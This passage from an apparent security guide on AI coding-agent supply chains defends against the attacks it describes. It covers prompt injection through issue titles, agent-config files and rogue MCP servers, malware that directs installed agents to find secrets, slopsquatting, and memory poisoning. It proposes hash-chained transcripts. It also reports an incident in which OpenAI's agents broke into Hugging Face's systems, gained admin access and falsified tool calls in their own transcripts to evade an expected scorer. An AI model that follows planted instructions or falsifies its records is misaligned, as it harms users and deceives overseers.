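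The next day Khan received an anonymous e-mail from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials, and he forwarded the information to Cline. The company replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens.

On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The program itself was identical to the previous version, but an added install script installed OpenClaw, the personal agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes. Cline published a clean version at 19:23, almost eight hours after the unauthorised one, and revoked the right token.

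| Date | What failed | Control that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December | Strangers could start an agent that had a shell | Let only maintainers start it, or give it no shell |
| 21 December | The issue workflow and the release job shared a cache | Build releases without a cache |
| Already in place | Nightly tokens could publish ordinary releases | A separate package and publisher account for nightly versions |
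| 1 January | Nobody acted on the report | A monitored security inbox with a deadline for replies |
| 9 February | Cline deleted the wrong token | Try the old token and confirm that it no longer works |
| 11 February | Cline repeated its assurance after a warning | Test the token again |
| 17 February | One stolen token was enough to publish | Approval by a second person, enforced by npm |

#### What happened and what could have happened

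Khan warned that an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers through the editor extension, which many of them update automatically. Cline checked every release on its four distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February and found that only version 2.3.0 was unauthorised.

The attacker probably got the token through the issue workflow, but this hasn't been proven. Khan had shown on his own copy of the repository that Claude would follow instructions in an issue title. He also found suspicious failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, which looked like traces of a tampered cache. But he wrote that he couldn't tell how the attacker had first got in, and Cline's post-mortem describes only what an attacker could have done. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the workflow.

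Likhith puts downloads of version 2.3.0 at about 4,000. The AI Incident Database quotes an estimate of around 90,000 downloads in a normal week, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly the package's usual traffic. That traffic probably includes automated builds and repeat downloads, and nobody has published how many people ended up with OpenClaw.

Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and posed no security risk. Likhith calls it a dangerous payload because it has broad access to the machine and keeps running in the background. Cline is right that it wasn't malware, but an agent with that much access is a risk on a machine whose owner doesn't know it is there. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but it probably didn't matter here because the script installed the latest version.

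### Flaws in the vendors' own repositories

Cline's settings were unusually permissive, but Elad Meged of Novee Security found related weaknesses in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, where the companies' agents ran in their default configuration. He presented the full attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) describes the common cause: the software marks something as safe at one stage, and a later component relies on that mark when doing something more powerful. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) lists the vendors' responses.

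| Agent | What Meged demonstrated | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Text in an issue led to code execution and the theft of credentials | Anthropic issued several patches and a CVE number |
| Gemini CLI | The agent got around limits on its commands and could reach credentials | Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and changed what the agent trusts when no user is present |
| Codex | One run could leave instructions in an AGENTS.md file for a later run with more permissions | OpenAI separated the runs and documented the file as untrusted input |

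The vendors have patched all the flaws, but patching an agent doesn't change the workflows that other projects have copied. Underhill warns that organisations using similar default configurations may still be at risk.

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, each after Anthropic had patched the previous one. Even after Anthropic had removed shell access, he extracted secrets through commands that the agent could run without approval. Removing shell access would have made the Cline attack much harder, but because secrets can still leak without it, a job that strangers can start also shouldn't hold valuable secrets.

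### Malware that uses installed agents

An attacker can also start with an ordinary malicious package and then use any agent already on the victim's machine. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of build tools with about six million installs a week. Nx's own account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), traces the break-in to a workflow that could run text from the title of a proposed change as a command. The attackers used this flaw to steal an npm token, and the malicious versions stayed available for four hours. They didn't need an agent to get in, though Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* reports an estimate that Claude Code had written the faulty workflow.

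The malware collected tokens and other secrets with ordinary code. It also looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and told them to search for sensitive files. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts more than 1,700 users whose secrets appeared in public repositories. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public.

Ordinary code did most of the damage, and the agents contributed little. About half of the victims had one of the three agents. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs, and Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases the agents searched only Nx's own folder. They produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files Wiz examined contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. A current agent would probably search much better,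 but it might also refuse more often.

A 2026 campaign called SANDWORM_MODE went further by changing the agents themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that the security company Socket found the malware in at least 19 npm packages under two publisher names. Some of the packages imitated AI tools such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, according to SecurityWeek. The malware spread using stolen npm and GitHub credentials and collected keys for nine model providers. It also added a rogue MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server contained text meant to make the agent send out credentials.

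SC Media says the rogue server is new compared with Shai-Hulud, a worm that hit roughly 800 npm packages in late 2025. Socket couldn't establish whether the same people wrote both. npm no longer carries the 19 packages, but deleting a package from a machine may leave the server in the agent's settings. A team that hashes those settings would notice the extra server, and agents that load their configuration only from a signed release would not load it.

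### Packages that don't exist

In the Nx and SANDWORM_MODE cases, someone had to install a malicious package, and agents increasingly do the installing. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine, not counting dependencies.

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. As with the unregistered names in documentation files, an attacker can publish malware under such a name and wait for someone to install it. This is called slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues did the best-known early study, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%.

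In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. The rates of invented packages ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, no longer stood out, at 4.8%. But the lowest rate was no better than that of the best model of 2024, also 3.6%. Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some real packages as invented. The current figures are based on repeated checks against the live registries.

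All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registers one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Few people seem to be doing this so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, while others may have been harmless reservations. If we multiply this registration rate by the share of package mentions that are invented, roughly one mention in 2,000 led to a name that somebody registered in that period. This is an average, and a sensible attacker would pick the names that models repeat most often.

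Churilov also accidentally made the list of shared names public for six months. Published names were no more likely to be registered than unpublished ones, but the comparison was too small to detect an increase unless the registration rate reached about 10%. More worryingly, at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware that the registries removed.

These models answered without tools. An agent can look up a name or notice a failed installation, but Churilov didn't test whether that removes the problem. Looking up the name may not be enough, because *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI, the main Python registry, as low-quality or look-alike packages. A useful check therefore has to cover who published the package and how long it has existed.

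An agent can also get a bad package name from someone else. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that agents setting up projects followed the installation instructions without questioning package names, sources or versions, although the same models recognised the attacks when asked to check. A short security prompt, combined with an automatic check before each installation, closed most of this gap. The automatic check is more dependable than the prompt because planted text can't override it.

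### Outdated and vulnerable versions

Even when an agent picks the right package, it may choose a vulnerable version. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared 117,062 dependency changes that agents and people had proposed in popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. In 87% of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable version, a fixed one was already available. Overall, the agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

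The two groups were probably doing different work, so their results are not directly comparable. Human proposals brought in about six dependencies each on average, and agent proposals about one, which suggests that the human ones included many bulk updates. When people chose an unsafe version, a fixed one was available 83% of the time. But the agents' mistakes were harder to fix, because moving to a safe version required a major upgrade, which can break existing code, in 37% of the agents' cases and 13% of the human ones.

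*YUL* (2026) proposes software that rejects any version except the latest. With it, Claude Opus switched to the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had used an outdated version, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. But the latest release is also the one the fewest people have examined, and on the morning of 17 February, the latest version of Cline was the unauthorised one.

### Controls on what an agent may install

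A waiting period avoids that problem by blocking any version that is too new. StepSecurity's check uses two days by default. A one-day wait would have blocked both the Cline release and the malicious Nx versions. Waiting can work even if everybody does it, because detection doesn't always depend on a victim's report. StepSecurity noticed the Cline release because it had an unusual publisher and no provenance attestation.

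Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) describes npm's version of this setting, which was added in February. The blogger Robert notes that it is off by default, whereas pnpm, another installer for the same packages, waits 24 hours by default. The waiting period also delays security fixes. npm has added a warning for when this happens and a way to exempt chosen packages. A sensible way to combine the setting with *YUL*'s rule is to require the newest version that has passed the waiting period, with an exception for urgent fixes.

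Another control stops packages from running code during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that npm now ignores install scripts from dependencies unless the project allows them, and Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, dates the release to 8 July. The Cline and Nx attacks both relied on such scripts. An attacker can still put harmful code in the program itself, where it runs on first use. Some legitimate packages also need a script to compile their components, so their installation will fail until somebody allows it. An agent trying to finish its task might well allow the script itself, so a person has to control which scripts are allowed.

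npm also scans new packages before anyone can install them, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). This usually takes about five minutes. It should catch known malware, but a release like Cline's, which only installs another legitimate program, may pass.

The strictest control is a list of approved packages. It blocks all invented names and look-alikes, but somebody has to maintain the list, and an agent that needs a new package has to wait. That delay is probably tolerable for an established product, where new dependencies are fairly rare, and very annoying for a prototype.

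The invented team keeps its same-day rule for security fixes and adds these rules for everything else the agent wants to install:

| What the agent wants to install | Result |
|---|---|
| An approved package, in a version at least five days old | It installs, with scripts off |
| An approved package, in a newer version | The agent gets the newest version that is old enough |
| A package that isn't on the list | The agent explains why it needs it, and a developer decides |
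| Anything new during the nightly job | The job fails |

### Controls on who can publish

Cline has removed its AI issue workflows and says that any future ones will have read-only access and no shell. An agent without a shell can't run the program to reproduce a bug. A maintainer could read the issue first and then start a session with more access, but bug reporters would wait longer for an answer. Both kinds of session need a model provider key, so the project should give each a separate one with a spending limit.

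Cline also stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. This makes each release a few minutes slower, which seems a very small drawback. The Codex flaw shows that working folders need the same separation, because one agent can leave behind a file that the next agent follows as instructions.

Both Cline and Nx switched to Trusted Publishing, which uses short-lived credentials. According to Gooding, npm is also phasing out some uses of tokens that bypass two-factor login. But short-lived credentials help only if the old tokens no longer work. Likhith says Cline's earlier npm releases already came through Trusted Publishing, while Cline presents its attestations as new in version 2.4.0. Either way, the old token could still publish from outside the pipeline. npm also installed the Cline and Nx releases even though they lacked attestations.

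Short-lived credentials also don't stop an attacker whose code is already running inside the release job, because that code can request a credential just as the real release would. Requiring human approval protects against this. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a setting that only lets a workflow queue releases, which then wait for a maintainer's approval. npm's enforcement matters because attackers can bypass an approval rule that the registry doesn't enforce. Cline told Khan that its production releases had already required a maintainer's approval, but the stolen token bypassed that process.

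Requiring a maintainer's approval means that even an urgent fix has to wait until one is available. The maintainer also needs something useful to review, such as a comparison with the previous release. In Cline's case, that comparison would have shown a new version number and one added script, which would have been hard to miss. But a real attacker could hide a change among hundreds of others.

The team in the invented example splits its nightly work into two jobs on separate machines, with no shared cache. The agent's job reads the titles of closed issues and writes the release notes, and the only secret it holds is the model key. The other job builds the software, attaches the notes as plain text without running any part of them, and puts the release in a queue. Jonas reviews the changed files in the morning, and the signing step runs only after he approves. The customers are sports clubs,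 and few are likely to mind getting the nightly version at about nine o'clock instead of three.

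## Recording, protecting and reusing agent transcripts

In the hypothetical team's inventory, only the stored transcripts have no owner, and anyone with a login on the build machine can edit them. The agent reads the transcripts when it resumes work, so someone who edits one can hide what the agent did before and change what it does next.

### What a transcript holds

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format with six kinds of entry. One of Lena's sessions might contain all of them:

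| Kind of entry | Example | Why it needs care |
|---|---|---|
| User message | Lena asks for a fix to issue 412 | She may have pasted a password into it |
| Model's reply | "I fixed the bug and ran the tests" | It may not be true |
| Tool call | A request to read issue 412 | Its inputs may include private data |
| Tool output | The text of the issue | A customer wrote it |
| Reasoning | The model's notes on what to do next | The notes may not reflect why it acted |
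| System event | Ruth changes the system prompt | Logs often leave such changes out |

The format can also record the model's version and the commit the agent was working on, and an investigator will need both.

One use of an agent's transcript is as evidence after an incident, when it may be the only record of what the model had read before it acted. It can't serve that purpose if entries are missing or altered.

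Transcripts also become input to later work:

- When a user resumes a session, the agent loads the old messages and tool outputs into its context.
- A system that replays a journal restarts an interrupted run by going through the recorded steps. It takes the tool outputs from the journal instead of calling the tools again, which prevents the agent from posting the same comment twice. But if someone has changed a stored output, no fresh call will reveal it.
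- An agent with long-term memory saves selected facts from one session and looks them up in others.
- A company may train a model on transcripts. It can't later remove a single bad entry from the trained model as it could from a file.

Hostile text that entered once can return by any of these routes, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

Transcripts can also expose secrets. If an agent opens a settings file that contains a key, the key goes into the transcript. Everyone with a login may then be able to read it, even if only one user can read the settings file.

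### Chaining the entries

A program can make later edits to a log detectable by linking its entries with hashes. Call the entries r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and let H be a hash function such as SHA-256. The program starts from a fixed value h₀ and computes a hash for each new entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Each hash covers its own entry and the previous hash, so the latest hash depends on the whole log. The program regularly sends the latest hash to an outside party, who keeps it.

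Here is a short log from the team's nightly job, with invented hashes of four characters and 0000 as the starting value:

| i | Entry rᵢ | Hash hᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:00:04, session starts with release 41 | H(0000, r₁) = 5e21 |
| 2 | 03:00:09, `closed_issues` returns 12 titles | H(5e21, r₂) = c40b |
| 3 | 03:01:30, agent writes the release notes | H(c40b, r₃) = 91fa |

At 03:02 the job sends 91fa to a company that stores hashes for its customers.

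Suppose an intruder plants an instruction in one of the titles and later changes "12" to "11" in entry 2 to hide it. Anyone who checks the log hashes the altered entry together with 5e21 and gets 2d77. The hash recorded in the log is c40b, so entry 2 is wrong.

A more careful intruder would recompute the hashes as well. The second hash becomes 2d77 and the third becomes H(2d77, r₃) = e803, even though entry 3 hasn't changed. The log now looks consistent, but it ends in e803 and the outside company has 91fa. To avoid detection, the intruder would have to find false entries that still produce 91fa, which a good hash function makes practically impossible.

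In this second case, the team knows that someone changed the log but not where. To find the altered entry, it would need an earlier hash from the outside company or a second copy of the log.

Whoever checks the log has to follow the chain from start to finish, which the verification routine in Madatha's control system doesn't do.

The outside party matters because a team can't prove much with a chain it keeps and signs itself. If someone deletes entry 3, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain that ends in c40b. A dishonest team could also keep two chains and show a different one to each auditor. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, names both as gaps that an outside log can close. In the design in Emirdag (2026), *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, the company that runs the agent signs the records and an independent custodian registers them.

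Even then, the newest entries are unprotected until the job sends the next hash. An intruder who controls the build machine at 03:01 can rewrite the whole session before 03:02. The job could send a hash after every entry, but then it would have to stop or continue unprotected whenever the outside service was down. A sensible compromise is to send a hash before each action that changes something outside the machine, and another at the end of the session.

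### What a chain cannot show

If a program writes a false entry, the chain preserves it just as it would a true one. The chain also can't show unrecorded events, such as what a script did after the agent started it and moved on.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) requires a record to distinguish a request that the agent sent from a response that it received, so nobody can present an attempted payment as a completed one. But a "confirmed" result shows only that the recording program received certain bytes in reply. If an attacker forged the reply on its way to the agent, even a correctly working program would record a success that never happened.

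Mih also requires a record of every action that a rule blocked or a person refused. Without these records, a team can't show that its controls ever worked. Another field shows whether an action was approved by a person or automatically under a policy, although a program could still enter a false value.

Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. A hash can prove that the model wrote "I am closing this issue because it is a duplicate", but not that this was why it closed the issue. Investigators should treat these stated reasons as leads and check them against the tool calls. Sometimes they can't read part of the record, such as the encrypted item that Codex keeps from a long conversation.

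### How METR used agent records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another.

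The investigators checked how complete the transcripts were by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. But most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because container resets had wiped recent history, and others seemed to stop early. The investigators estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

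The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of a run but none for individual actions, so it was hard to tell which of two agents acted first. The investigators estimated the times of individual actions and tested their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had found the exact time.

More than 7% of the transcripts, or at least 90, contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject their results, which gave them a motive. All the falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but acknowledged that a sufficiently good falsification might leave no trace in the transcript.

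A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these calls, since the entries were false from the start. It would have helped establish whether agents later edited the stored messages or transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent do so successfully, but couldn't rule it out. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. Hashes stored elsewhere before agents gained that access could have shown whether the earlier messages had changed.

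Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents produced well over 1,000 pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators didn't catch these agents lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. The work used about $400,000 in model credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though that includes some experiments.

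The evidence was therefore good enough to establish the main events but weaker on details and motives. Few companies could afford this kind of investigation, which is a strong reason to keep logs that people can search without a model's help.

### What to log

The NSA recommends logging every tool call and model call, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. An investigator should be able to follow a sequence of actions from one session to the next. The logs should also help the operator notice malformed or repeated requests, failed authorisation and attempts to exceed permissions. The agency suggests sending the logs to the company's existing security monitoring.

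According to the NSA, many MCP systems record only minimal operational data or keep no logs at all.

A hash of each tool output is enough to confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but an investigator can't recover the text of a customer's issue from the hash alone. Since planted text usually arrives in a tool output, the team has to keep the outputs themselves for a while and store the hashes in the chained log.

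The log should also come from more than one source. The falsified tool calls in METR's investigation would be much easier to notice when compared with a record the agent couldn't influence. For the invented team, that second record comes from the gateway in front of the issue tracker, which logs the request actually sent. If the transcript shows one call and the gateway shows another, Ruth knows something is wrong. MCP's trace identifiers can help her match the two.

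### Proposed formats for signed records

Most proposals for signed agent records come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. These proposals build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an architecture for registering signed statements in a log that only grows. Slides from a July meeting of the SCITT group list the architecture as a finished standard, RFC 9943 (IETF, 2026). RFC 9942, which defines the log's receipts, followed on 30 June.

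These standards work for any kind of statement and don't define what an agent's record should contain. The documents that do are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless the author updates or replaces them.

| Draft | What it would standardise | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | A format for whole conversations | First version, February 2026; due to expire on 29 August |
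| Emirdag | Action records that an independent custodian registers | First version, April 2026; due to expire on 15 October |
| Toraman | Signed, chained receipts for single actions | June 2026 |
| Mih | The outcome of each action, including refusals | Revision 06, 24 November 2026; valid until 28 May 2027 |

In May, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on auditing agents, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as co-proponents (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Existing logs and login systems each record part of what happens, but when a task involves several companies, nothing connects the user's intention, the chain of agents that received the task, their permissions and the final action. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another draft from May, describes an extra layer of shared records to connect them. The IETF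 declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July.

That leaves the agent formats without a working group. At the SCITT meeting later that month, Mih proposed that the group adopt only the part that turns a record into bytes and an identifier, and said the agent record itself would remain an individual draft.

Mih also reported a compatibility test among seven independent parties. Several of them independently computed the same hash from the same record, which is easy to get wrong. One party had to discover that it should hash an identifier's raw bytes, not the letters and digits used to write it. Results for one of the planned tests were still awaiting the participants' review.

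The test shows that different programs can check one another's records, but not that companies use them. All the software listed in Mih's November draft comes from Mih's own company, and none of it has reached version 1.0. That company also runs the public log, so someone who wants independent evidence would have to register the records elsewhere.

A team can already sign its transcripts. In-toto, the format SLSA uses for provenance attestations, can carry a signed statement about any file with a hash, including a transcript. But other people's tools won't be able to interpret the fields inside the transcript.

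#### Agent Trace

Code-attribution formats have the narrower purpose of recording which lines of a program came from AI. The best supported is Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), which links code to the model that wrote it and to the related conversation. It labels each contribution as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and leaves the storage location of the records to each tool.

Version 0.1.0 of the Agent Trace format appeared in January as a request for comments. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) names Cloudflare, Vercel, Google Jules and several other companies and projects as supporters. Use seems to have started slowly. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported early interest from teams and placed the format in its "Assess" category.

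If the invented team found that a planted instruction had influenced a session, attribution would let it list the code from that session and review it again. Cognition also describes the idea, in simplified form, as a way to check in prompts with every commit. But a team that did this literally would copy any secret in a prompt into the repository's history, where it is hard to remove and everyone with access to the code can read it.

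### Planted text in long-term memory

A few false entries in an agent's memory can be enough to mislead it. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) studied an attacker who could add entries to the store of past cases or documents that an agent consults. With fewer than one poisoned entry in 1,000, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. The agents retrieved the false entries only when a request contained a phrase the attacker had chosen, so they otherwise worked almost normally.

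An attacker may be able to plant false records in an agent's memory without direct access to the store. MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues described in 2025, targeted agents that share one memory among many users. The attacker was an ordinary user who sent requests that the agent saved. More than 95% of attempts put a false record into memory, and about 70% of attacks then succeeded.

Those results came from conditions that favoured the attacker. In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on agents that answer questions about hospital records, and found it much less effective when the memory already contained genuine entries. A new agent with an almost empty memory is therefore probably the easiest target. The tests used small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, so they are weak evidence about the best current models.

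Sunil and colleagues also tested defences that give each request or memory entry a trust score and ignore those that score too low. The threshold was hard to choose because one that was too strict rejected every entry, effectively leaving the agent with no memory, while one that was too loose let subtle attacks through.

A system that records where each memory entry came from doesn't have to judge the entry's content. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) describes a scheme that tags every entry with its source and quarantines anything that didn't come from the user. The agent may not base a high-privilege decision on a quarantined entry. In Chu's example of a web document that corrupts an agent's memory, the false entry would remain, but the agent couldn't use it to justify a payment.

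The draft, from July 2026, also lets a record of an action point to the state of the memory behind it. An auditor could then find that an agent had permission to make a payment and made it correctly, but based it on a quarantined tool output. Rampalli warns that the agent's operator could claim to have respected the quarantine, so the auditor needs access to the memory records to check. The draft specifies these records but does not measure how well quarantine works.

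Sources are also less clear than the scheme suggests. If Lena tells the agent to remember a workaround that a customer described in an issue, the instruction comes from her but the content comes from the customer. A summary of a whole session mixes everyone's text. The safe rule, which the team already uses for data during a session, is to treat anything the model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. This quarantines much of what an agent learns, including a lot of accurate and useful information, until a person approves it.

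### Keeping secrets out of permanent records

Nobody can quietly remove an entry from the log, and an outside party may hold a copy. This makes the log good evidence but a bad place for private data. Mih therefore sorts data into three groups before recording it. Harmless labels, such as an agent's name, can appear as plain text. Content that someone may need to verify later appears only as a hash. Users' identities and credentials must not enter the record in any form.

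The last rule covers hashes as well, because a hash hides a value only if there are too many possibilities to try. If a sports club gives its members four-digit numbers, for example, anyone with the log can hash all 10,000 possibilities in a moment and see which one matches the hash in the log.

For ordinary content, the team can solve this with a salt, a random value long enough to make guessing infeasible. The program draws a new salt sᵢ for each text tᵢ, puts only dᵢ = H(sᵢ, tᵢ) into the chained entry rᵢ, and stores the text and salt elsewhere. As long as both exist, an investigator can confirm that the text is the original. When the team deletes them, dᵢ stays in the log and every later hash remains valid, but nobody can recover the text.

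This also lets the team delete a single item. IETF slides on another record format propose the same ability, giving the example of removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace.

Credentials need to never enter the transcript. The surest way to ensure this is for the tool's program to add the key when it contacts a service, so the model never receives it. A scanner can remove keys in known formats before the program writes an entry, but it will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Mih recommends listing the fields that may enter the record and excluding everything else. A list of forbidden fields would let through any new field that a software update adds.

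If a transcript contains a working key, the team should replace the key as well as delete the text, because it can't know who has already read the transcript.

### Rules for the invented team

Required minimums for keeping logs vary. Birkholz and colleagues list six months for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act and 12 months under the payment-card industry's standard, with three months of logs available immediately. US federal cloud services must keep logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage. Birkholz and colleagues suggest at least 12 months as a general rule, but note that privacy law favors shorter retention.

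The team decides to keep the chained log for 12 months and the texts for 90 days. Ninety days would have been enough in the Cline case, where the unauthorised release came eight weeks after the vulnerable workflow was added. With a 30-day limit, the earliest transcripts would have been deleted by then.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Owner | Lena owns the transcripts and the log |
| Writing | A separate program records each entry; the agent can't change or delete the evidence copy |
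| Retention | Texts and salts for 90 days, the chained log for 12 months; Lena can suspend deletion during an investigation |
| Redaction | The program removes known kinds of credentials before it stores or hashes anything |
| Access | Lena and Ruth can read the evidence copy, and the system logs each time they do |
| Resuming a session | The program compares the agent's working copy with the evidence copy and refuses to resume if they differ |
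| Permissions after resuming | Old approvals don't count, and tool outputs are still untrusted |
| Nightly job | It starts fresh every night, with no transcript or memory from earlier runs |
| Memory | Each entry carries its source, date and session; text from outsiders stays in quarantine until a developer approves it |
| Training | Nobody trains a model on the transcripts, and the vendor's setting for this is off |

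The rule on old approvals protects the team if someone alters both copies. An intruder could then insert an entry in which Lena appears to approve a comment with private data, but the agent would still have to ask her. The rule will also annoy Lena, because she will have to repeat her approvals whenever she resumes a session, even if nobody has altered it.

The memory rule will probably take the most effort. Lena could review the quarantined entries once a week and delete any that nobody needs. She can add facts that matter to every session, such as how to start the test database, to the instruction file instead, where Karim reviews them like any other change.

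## Withdrawing and repairing a compromised component

In October 2026, credentials left in old agent transcripts helped an attacker tamper with Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which lets developers use the coding agent inside their editor. The code editor Cursor delivered the altered copies through its own extension marketplace for about 11 hours. Up to 5,000 people may have received one, and uninstalling it did not necessarily repair their machines.

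### The altered Claude Code extension

The attack started at one of Cursor's suppliers, Fireworks AI, which trains and runs models for other companies. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, explains that an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy agent transcripts from storage the two companies shared. The transcripts were mostly from 2025, and Cursor was allowed to use them for training models. A few contained credentials that nobody had removed. These let the attacker into some of Cursor's online tools, which held more credentials, including some that customers had sent to the support team.

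Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and serves downloads from a cache. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to put altered copies of the Claude Code extension directly into that cache. The altered copies were never on Open VSX, and Heaton (2026), in *An 11-hour wait would have stopped the Claude Code extension backdoor*, reports Microsoft's finding that they never appeared on npm or in Microsoft's own marketplace either.

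Many recipients probably did nothing unusual, because their editors update extensions in the background. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes 66 malicious lines placed before the genuine code. The lines were meant to give the attacker lasting login access to the machine. They also sent out details such as the names of settings that might hold passwords or keys, but not the passwords or keys themselves.

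Cursor's *Security notice*, first published on the day of the attack, explains that the attacker couldn't have logged in to most machines, because the extension lacked the administrator rights to switch on remote login. A developer who already had remote login switched on should probably assume that the attacker logged in. The figure of 5,000 is the maximum number of people who requested the altered versions, so it doesn't show how many machines ran them.

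| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds that someone has misused its internal credentials |
| Date not published | Cursor notices unauthorised activity, deactivates the supplier's key and starts replacing credentials |
| 29 October, 2:27 am Pacific time | The altered extension becomes available |
| 29 October, 1:35 pm | The exposure ends; Cursor removes the altered copies and shuts the marketplace down |
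| 30 October | Cursor begins notifying users; a clean version, 2.1.314, is available by this date |
| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen |

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) gives the first date. Cursor's update lists the second event before the attack on the extension. If that order is chronological, the attacker still had a working credential after Cursor had started replacing credentials. Cursor says it replaced the riskiest ones first, but a credential that can change what thousands of machines download should always be among those.

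According to David, Uber and Notion also trace incidents to Fireworks. David advises companies to restrict each supplier's key to the networks where the supplier needs it, and to practise cutting a supplier off quickly. Cursor has since added network restrictions where its service providers allow them. It also replaced all the credentials in its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure.

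### What a signature check could have caught

The attacker changed the extension after it had left Open VSX. A signature from Open VSX or Anthropic would not have matched the altered file, so an editor that required a valid signature would have refused to install it. The editor has to make this check itself, after the download, because a check made only before the marketplace stored the file would not have detected the later replacement.

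Cursor's documentation from before the incident describes signature verification as optional. It also describes automated malware analysis before the marketplace serves an extension, but this analysis evidently didn't stop copies placed directly in the cache. Microsoft's own marketplace signs every extension at publication (Microsoft, 2025).

A signature check would not have stopped the earlier theft of transcripts, because the attacker used a valid key to read genuine files. It also wouldn't help against someone with a leaked publishing token, a problem Open VSX faced in 2025. In response, Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic scanning at publication, which at least examines the file's contents.

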